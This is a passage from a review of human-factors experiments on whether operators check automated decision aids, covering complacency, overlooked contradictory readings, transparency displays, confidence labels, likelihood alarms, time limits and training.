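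Every fault had known symptoms, so the researchers could work out which readings a participant needed. The simplest faults required two readings, others required three or four, and the hardest required two readings and two test adjustments to the system. This gave the researchers the kind of standard for sufficient checking that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. As side tasks, participants also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

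Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) were the first to measure complacency in this way. In their experiment, 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis, and in a companion study 75% did. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of these experiments, the people who made the error had generally not opened all the readings they needed, and few of those who had opened them made it, so not opening the readings seemed to explain most of the errors.

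In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, 42 people worked with an aid that made 18 correct diagnoses over three blocks of 40 minutes before it made a wrong one. During the correct run, participants opened on average 93.5% of the readings they needed. They checked less as time went on, but only by skipping useful readings that they didn't need. Manzey and colleagues reasonably call this an optimisation.

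People with side tasks and a reliable aid kept consulting the raw evidence for two hours. This conflicts with the idea that any competing work leads people to accept automated recommendations without checking them. However, the side tasks were light, and unlike Lehman's drifting target, none required constant attention. The participants had also trained for about half a day, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to check every diagnosis. Operators without that preparation might behave differently.

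Participants skipped slightly more steps when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for the intermediate ones and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, participants whose aid would carry out the whole repair tended to open the readings but skip the test adjustments, which took longer. Someone trying to save effort would skip the same steps, though the differences are small.

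The method has a serious limitation for studying whether people read supporting information, because the aid gave a diagnosis and, in some versions, a list of actions, but no reasons for the diagnosis. Participants opened only raw evidence, so the clicks show how often they checked the aid, but not whether they would have read an explanation from it.

### Looking without noticing

When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 participants followed it, even though 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people who worked without an aid got it right.

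Click times showed that people who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, perhaps because they had noticed that something did not fit. People who followed the wrong diagnosis moved through the readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that they were still checking the readings, as their training required, but no longer taking in what they saw.

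They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. As soon as a participant responded to a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. This time 11 people followed the wrong diagnosis, and five of those had opened everything they needed. Four of the five could not report correctly what they had seen. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, but could not clearly explain why. Among the 77 people who caught the error, only four had a similar memory gap.

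Across the two experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the evidence against it. This proportion was higher than the researchers had expected from the earlier experiments. More than half of these people would therefore have looked like careful checkers in a record of clicks or fixations.

The false memories may instead have formed because participants were questioned after committing to a diagnosis. Some may have seen the low reading, dismissed it, and then remembered a value that suited their decision. The unchanged pace in the first experiment counts against this, because noticing a contradiction and explaining it away would probably take extra time. But only four people in the second experiment fit the description, which is too few to be sure. Manzey and colleagues also cite Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), who recorded airline pilots in a simulator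 looking at the autopilot's mode indicator and then acting as though they had not seen it.

The second experiment is further evidence against using checks as a measure of trust. Some participants received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. Their trust fell sharply, then recovered slowly over a run of correct diagnoses, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the whole session, compared with 92.0% for people who had not yet seen the aid fail.

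If trained people can open a reading and fail to notice that it contradicts the machine, they can surely also look at a line of explanation without taking it in. This may be the more likely failure for a busy operator, because she can look over the text in a glance but must take her attention off the target for several seconds to understand it. An eye tracker would record the glance, and a researcher using that record would count her as having read the explanation.

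### Reading the verdict and skipping the reasons

To observe directly what Lehman suspected, a researcher would need to study people who have a demanding second task or a tight deadline, and record separately their looks at the recommendation and at the reasons for it. The table compares the studies on those points.

| Study | Second task or time pressure | What the record covers | Separates verdict from reasons? |
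|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Searching camera feeds for threats | Fixations and pupil size, as measures of workload | No |
| Vogl and colleagues | Four cockpit tasks at once | Gaze on the four tasks | Not in the measures tabulated |
| Sun and colleagues | None described | Gaze on the evidence, the advice and the rating scales | No, the advice is a single area |
| *When Interfaces “Act for You”* | None described | Gaze on the chat, the products and the controls | No, the chat is a single area |
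| Manzey and colleagues | Two light side tasks | Clicks on raw evidence | No, the aid gave no reasons |

None of these studies observed busy operators reading the recommendation and skipping the reasons. When people had other work, the studies did not measure their attention to the reasons. They measured attention to the advice only when people were free to concentrate on it. The indirect evidence is mixed. Wright's first experiment shows that people with a second visual task can use reasons, at least when the reasons are short and people have something to compare them with. In her second experiment, people decided faster at level 3, possibly because they skipped the reasons, but there are several other possible explanations.

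Records showing that busy operators skip the supporting information would also not be enough to show that workload is the cause. People with no other task skip explanations too, as the hidden attention test in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* suggested. If tank spotters ignored the text on 70% of images while tracking a target with a joystick, and on 65% when the joystick was switched off, the second task would account for only 5 percentage points.

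## Whether better displays, more time or training get the supporting information used

Lehman's four-line display took about 7.5 seconds to read, half the time available for each image. Few operators with a target to track could spare that long, so a designer might reasonably blame the display. An operator who could take in the reasons at a glance would lose almost no time by looking at them. A quicker display would therefore help whether she had been skipping the reasons because she was overloaded or because she was saving effort.

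This argument is most persuasive for displays that also make errors quick to spot, as in the vehicle-assignment task from the University of Western Australia. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a vehicle's 26-minute journey. If the display gives only the aid's final figure of 40 minutes, the operator has to do the sum to check it. A fuller display puts a storm symbol and the number 14 on the vehicle's bar in a graph, so she only has to compare them with the map. The symbol is missing if the aid leaves out the storm, and the graph shows the wrong number if the aid adds 10 minutes instead of 14.

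*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of display. Its 193 participants had up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions, and the aid was 65% reliable for half of the missions and 90% reliable for the rest. Despite its extra information, people made correct decisions faster with the fuller display (13.5 seconds) than with the plainer one (18.0 seconds), and they rated their workload slightly lower. People rejected more good advice when the aid was less reliable, but only with the plainer display. Gegoff and colleagues think the fuller display was quick to use because it relied on symbols and graphs, whereas the displays in most earlier studies used text.

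Reviews of the wider literature are also mostly favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 experiments, which suggest a benefit that varies with the task, the type of machine and how well the display integrates the extra information. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) statistically combines results from 81 studies, by Rajabiyazdi's (2023) count. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that this meta-analysis found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also that transparency made people depend more on automation.

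Rajabiyazdi's separate meta-analysis of ten studies, however, did not establish an average improvement in performance, though ten studies may be too few to detect one. Even a rise in average accuracy may only mean that people agreed with the aid more often.

### Fuller displays and wrong advice

The gains in the vehicle experiments came when the aid's advice was correct. With the 90% reliable aid, Gegoff and colleagues' participants accepted 35% of wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 33% with the plainer one. These estimates are rough, because that aid erred in at most 12 of the 120 missions, but participants showed no sign of rejecting bad advice more often when they could get the reasons more quickly.

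Faster decisions may mean that people are checking less rather than checking more efficiently. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with more supporting information verified the automation less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The paper treats the reduction in checking as a benefit. That is reasonable if the checks were redundant, but a designer trying to restore checking would want the opposite result.

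Written explanations have done no better. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was responding to their movements in a hostile way. An aid that was right 87% of the time highlighted the most likely ship. Half the participants also saw a line of text giving the reason, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of their last 15 moves. Hostile ships kept to their pattern on about three moves in four, so participants should have taken a much lower count as a sign that the aid might be wrong.

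Participants agreed with the aid on 71% of the trials where it was wrong. People who saw the reasons agreed on 74% of these trials and those who did not agreed on 68%, but the difference was not significant. Those who saw the reasons did trust the aid slightly more.

The participants apparently noticed the text. They spent 2.3 seconds on the move when it first appeared, up from 1.7 seconds on the move before, and Patton and colleagues take this as a sign that they processed it. The extra 0.6 seconds is enough to read two or three words at an ordinary pace. Perhaps most participants read only the ship's number or the count, or perhaps a few read the whole line and the rest ignored it. Patton and colleagues suggest that remembering the movements of six ships left little capacity for using the explanation. If so, one demanding task can cause the overload that Lehman attributed to two tasks.

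Giving reasons for the AI's recommendations clearly did harm in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), although the task was easy and had no time limit. Ninety people used a map to choose between two driving routes. A simulated AI recommended switching to the alternative route, correctly on 15 problems and wrongly on four. For half the participants, it also gave a reason, such as an accident or snowfall that would cause a delay. When the AI was wrong, the map clearly showed that the disruption was not on the original route.

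People who saw the reasons followed wrong recommendations about 25 percentage points more often than people who did not. They followed right recommendations about five points less often, so the reasons had not simply made them more willing to agree. The text may have drawn attention to what had happened and away from where it had happened. Or any reason at all may make advice seem sounder. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* cites a study by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted explanations that added nothing to what they already knew.

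The experimenters had modelled this task on Wright's convoy experiments. In the first of those, short reasons had the opposite effect. Wright's participants were busier, so a lighter workload cannot explain why they did better. They may have tested each reason because they had a commander's messages to compare it with.

The table compares people's acceptance of advice with less and with more supporting information. The second row leaves out participants who also saw the aid's confidence level.

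| Study | Information added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | Symbols and sums behind each score | 88% → 94% (both aids; participants also had to judge the aid's information correctly) | 33% → 35% (90% reliable aid) |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Graphs and symbols | 85% → 91% | 28% → 27% |
| Patton and colleagues | A line of text | Unclear; 86% → 88% of all advice | 68% → 74% |
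| *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* | A reason for the change of route | About 5 points lower | About 25 points higher |

Only the route-planning study found a clear change in people's acceptance of wrong advice, which increased. The evidence therefore supports the designers' case fairly well when the aim is to get people to accept good advice quickly, but there is little evidence so far that their approach helps people reject wrong advice.

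### Who benefits, and when people ask for more

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* compared no, medium and high transparency in the vehicle task. More information helped people with higher attention control use the aid more accurately, but made no difference for people with lower attention control. If a second task has a similar effect to low attention control, fuller displays would help least when operators are busiest. The earlier finding that a fuller display did not offset the harm from a second task fits that idea.

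Another approach is to let operators choose when to see the supporting information. Tatasciore and colleagues expected people to read this information properly if they had asked for it, and tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. For part of each session, participants could choose the fuller display mission by mission. They chose it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. They used the aid no more accurately than when the researchers chose the display for them.

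The average conceals large differences between people. Of the 161 participants, 33 never chose the fuller display and 16 always did.

Participants in the first experiment rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. The missions for which they chose the fuller display had an average rating of 5.5 out of 10, and the others 3.9. They seem to have saved effort on the easier missions, but without weighing that effort against the stakes. They chose the fuller display about equally often whether a mistake would reduce their bonus by a lot (40%) or a little (37%).

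People may have been right to do without the fuller display, because it did little for accuracy in these experiments even when everyone had to use it. Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to call 41% too low, and they mention an earlier study in which people who could request such information did so on 68% of trials.

### Showing how certain the aid is

An operator who cannot check every recommendation might prefer to know which ones most need checking. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, half of the 131 participants saw a label showing whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being correct, and the figures were accurate.

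People used the labels. They accepted more advice of both kinds when it was labelled "highly confident", and rejected 64% of wrong recommendations with that label, compared with 74% of those labelled "somewhat confident". But people with the labels performed no better overall than people without them.

This may be because participants had little to gain from following the labels more closely. Their acceptance rates imply that they made about 88% of decisions correctly on "highly confident" missions, slightly fewer than the 90% they would have got right by always following the aid. On "somewhat confident" missions they got about 82% right, far better than the aid's 60%. If they had followed every "highly confident" recommendation and handled the rest as they did, their overall accuracy would have risen by only about one percentage point. The labels could have saved them a good deal of checking,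 but they had no other task to spend the time on.

Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from showing a confidence score beside an aid's advice on steering a ship away from a collision. Participants followed 61% of the wrong recommendations with the score and 51% without it, but the difference was not significant. The scores only weakly reflected the aid's accuracy. On the easiest problems, the aid was always right but displayed only 75–80% confidence. On the hardest, it was wrong 41% of the time and displayed 65–69%. An operator who relied on these scores to decide when to check the aid would have checked the easy problems nearly as often as the hard ones.

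Even accurate confidence scores can mislead people. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about icing along with the aid's current confidence. These pilots were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but many made it a rule to disagree whenever confidence was low, and so rejected good advice.

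### Likelihood alarms

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a way of conveying certainty to people who were busy with another task. Their participants had a similar combination of tasks to Lehman's. The main task was tracking, and the secondary task was to monitor a display of four numbers and decide whether they came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automated monitor estimated how likely a signal was and conveyed this in the alert itself, by colour or synthetic speech, which they call a likelihood alarm display.

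An ordinary alarm is either on or off. A likelihood alarm uses a single colour or spoken phrase to convey both the verdict and its certainty, so the operator can't take in the verdict without the certainty. This avoids the problem with Lehman's display, which put the reasons below the verdict, so people could read the verdict alone.

An invented example shows the benefit. An automated monitor gives 40 alerts in an hour, of which 24 are genuine, and checking each one takes the operator away from tracking for four seconds. With a binary alarm, the operator can check all 40, which takes 160 seconds, or accept them all and respond needlessly to 16. If the monitor instead sorts the same alerts into 20 "likely" ones, of which 19 are genuine, and 20 "possible" ones, of which five are genuine, the operator can respond to the first group at once and check only the second. The checking then takes 80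 seconds, and the operator responds needlessly to one alert.

Sorkin and colleagues found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to the load. Wiczorek and Manzey tested checking more directly in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Their participants also had two tasks, and some could compare alerts with the raw data. Being able to check improved decisions about the alerts with both binary and likelihood alarms, but it made people worse at the other task only with binary alarms. People did best when they had likelihood alarms and could check the data.

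This is the best evidence that a display can get busy people to check recommendations without harming their other work. It may also explain why the confidence labels had so little effect in the vehicle task, because knowing which checks to skip helps an operator only if she has something else to do with the time she saves.

Not all the evidence is favourable. Colcombe ran four dissertation experiments in which alarms from a cockpit traffic display interrupted a tracking task or a memory task. Lower alarm thresholds gave more false alerts and made people worse at these tasks, and likelihood alerts, which show how certain each alert is, did not prevent this. A plausible reason is that every alert interrupts the operator, however uncertain it is, so grading the alerts can save her a check but cannot prevent the interruption.

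Likelihood alarms also give no reasons for their ratings. A colour can direct an operator to a doubtful recommendation, but she has to find any error herself, and she may accept a wrong recommendation that the machine rates as almost certainly correct.

Spoken reasons would be more informative and would let the user keep her eyes on the target, but speech is slow and she cannot skim it. At two and a half words a second, Lehman's two-line display would take over six seconds to read aloud and his four-line display about 12, most of a 15-second trial. Pictures are faster and can show exactly what the aid has left out, but she has to look away from the target to see them. A spoken word or two about certainty, with a picture available for doubtful cases, might combine the advantages of both.

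### A longer time to decide

Giving operators more time makes sense only if time pressure is what stops them from checking. Tatasciore and Loft's participants used advice more accurately with 25 seconds than with 12. But once people have a comfortable amount of time, they seem to leave much of it unused. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants had 25 seconds per mission and spent about 11 on a correct decision, yet they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues allowed a minute, and correct decisions took less than 20 seconds on average. Participants in both studies had time to spare, so another ten seconds would probably have changed little.

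Extra time makes more sense where the system's reasons are slow to understand. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 ship's navigators the output of an automatic collision-avoidance system. More information improved the navigators' understanding of the situation without raising their workload, but they took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. The researchers advise caution about using such displays when time is critical.

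None of these experiments shows what a longer time limit would do for people with a second task, who might spend all the extra time on that task. Lehman's participants answered after about eight of their 15 seconds, and with 30 seconds some might just have tracked the target for longer.

### Relief from the tracking task

Removing the second task is based on the assumption that people skip the reasons for a recommendation because that task uses up their attention. The best support for this is still the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, but their participants were not shown any such reasons.

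Giving people more time and fewer tasks is unlikely to be enough to make them use the supporting information. The route planners had no second task and no deadline, yet they followed 46% of wrong recommendations. Patton and colleagues' participants had one task and could make up to 35 moves before answering.

An employer could rarely remove the second task completely. Software could take over the tracking for a few seconds whenever a recommendation appears, but the operator might then watch the software instead of reading the reasons. It would be fairly easy to test this in Lehman's task by keeping the target still for five seconds after each recommendation for half the participants. If they looked at the supporting information more than the others did, and the information could expose errors, overload would become a much better explanation.

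### Experience of failures

Showing trainees the aid's mistakes can help if they skip checks because they think the aid is more reliable than it is. They may overtrust it, or they may be sensibly saving effort based on a wrong estimate of its reliability. This training should do little for someone who knows how reliable the aid is but has no time to check it.

In the life-support simulation by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, participants also had side tasks to do, and those who had seen the aid fail early on checked slightly more of the readings they needed. The side tasks were light, however, and seeing the aid fail may not help people who open every reading and still miss that the readings contradict the aid.

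For Lehman's participants, this training would have added almost nothing, because the feedback already showed them the aid's errors.

Training could instead teach people how the aid works. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students beforehand that the steering aid took account of the rules for avoiding collisions, which normally call for a right turn. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose aid had ignored those rules. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study. Studies in this literature rarely find both improvements. But the aid had also changed between the two studies, so the instructions may not have caused the improvements. Each student also received only four wrong recommendations.

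Practice with the display may matter as much as instruction. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, the fuller display made no difference in the first block of 50 missions. By the third block, people using it were better at telling right advice from wrong than people using the plainer display, and they made correct decisions faster. This kind of practice makes the displayed reasons quicker to use, so it could help whether people skip them because they are overloaded or because they want to save effort. The benefit might take much longer to appear if trainees also have to track a target, since they would have fewer chances to study the display.

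### A judgement before the advice appears

Making people commit to an answer before they see the recommendation is based on the assumption that the recommendation would otherwise replace their own search, as in automation bias. It should work whatever their level of trust. The studies by Cao and colleagues and by Rieger and Manzey gave mixed results under time limits, and neither included a continuous second task.

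Delaying advice without making people commit to an answer first has not achieved much. Patton and colleagues delayed their aid until the sixth move, partly so that people would gather evidence of their own, but participants still agreed with most of its errors. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, people studied each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before any advice appeared, but the fuller display did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. They could not have reached an answer before the advice came, because the vehicles' scores were hidden until then.

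A designer could go further and leave out the recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had 142 students choose vehicles both with and without recommendations, and most of the students also saw the system's calculations. Without recommendations, they were slightly better at judging whether the calculations were accurate (94% correct, compared with 93%), but they chose the right vehicle on fewer missions (85%, compared with 89%). Leaving out the recommendation is therefore worthwhile only if wrong recommendations are especially harmful.

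More encouragingly, those scores show that people can read supporting information closely when they know they will be asked about it. After each mission, students who had seen the calculations had three seconds to say whether the calculations were accurate, and on about 35% of missions they were not. The students were correct 93% of the time, so they caught at least four-fifths of the inaccuracies, even if every mistake was a missed inaccuracy. However, Gegoff and colleagues did not compare them with people who were not asked, and the students had up to a minute per mission and nothing else to do.

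An operator who has to give her own verdict first must examine the raw evidence, but she may then have no use for the aid's reasons. Asking her about those reasons would make her read them, but that helps only if the reasons can expose an error.

Both take time from a second task. If Lehman had required a verdict before showing the aid's, the participant who scanned each image by quarters could have had as little as three seconds for both the advice and the target. Requiring a first judgement only when the aid's estimate is uncertain would take less time. Wiczorek and Manzey's results suggest that busy people could manage selective checks like these, though their participants chose for themselves when to check.
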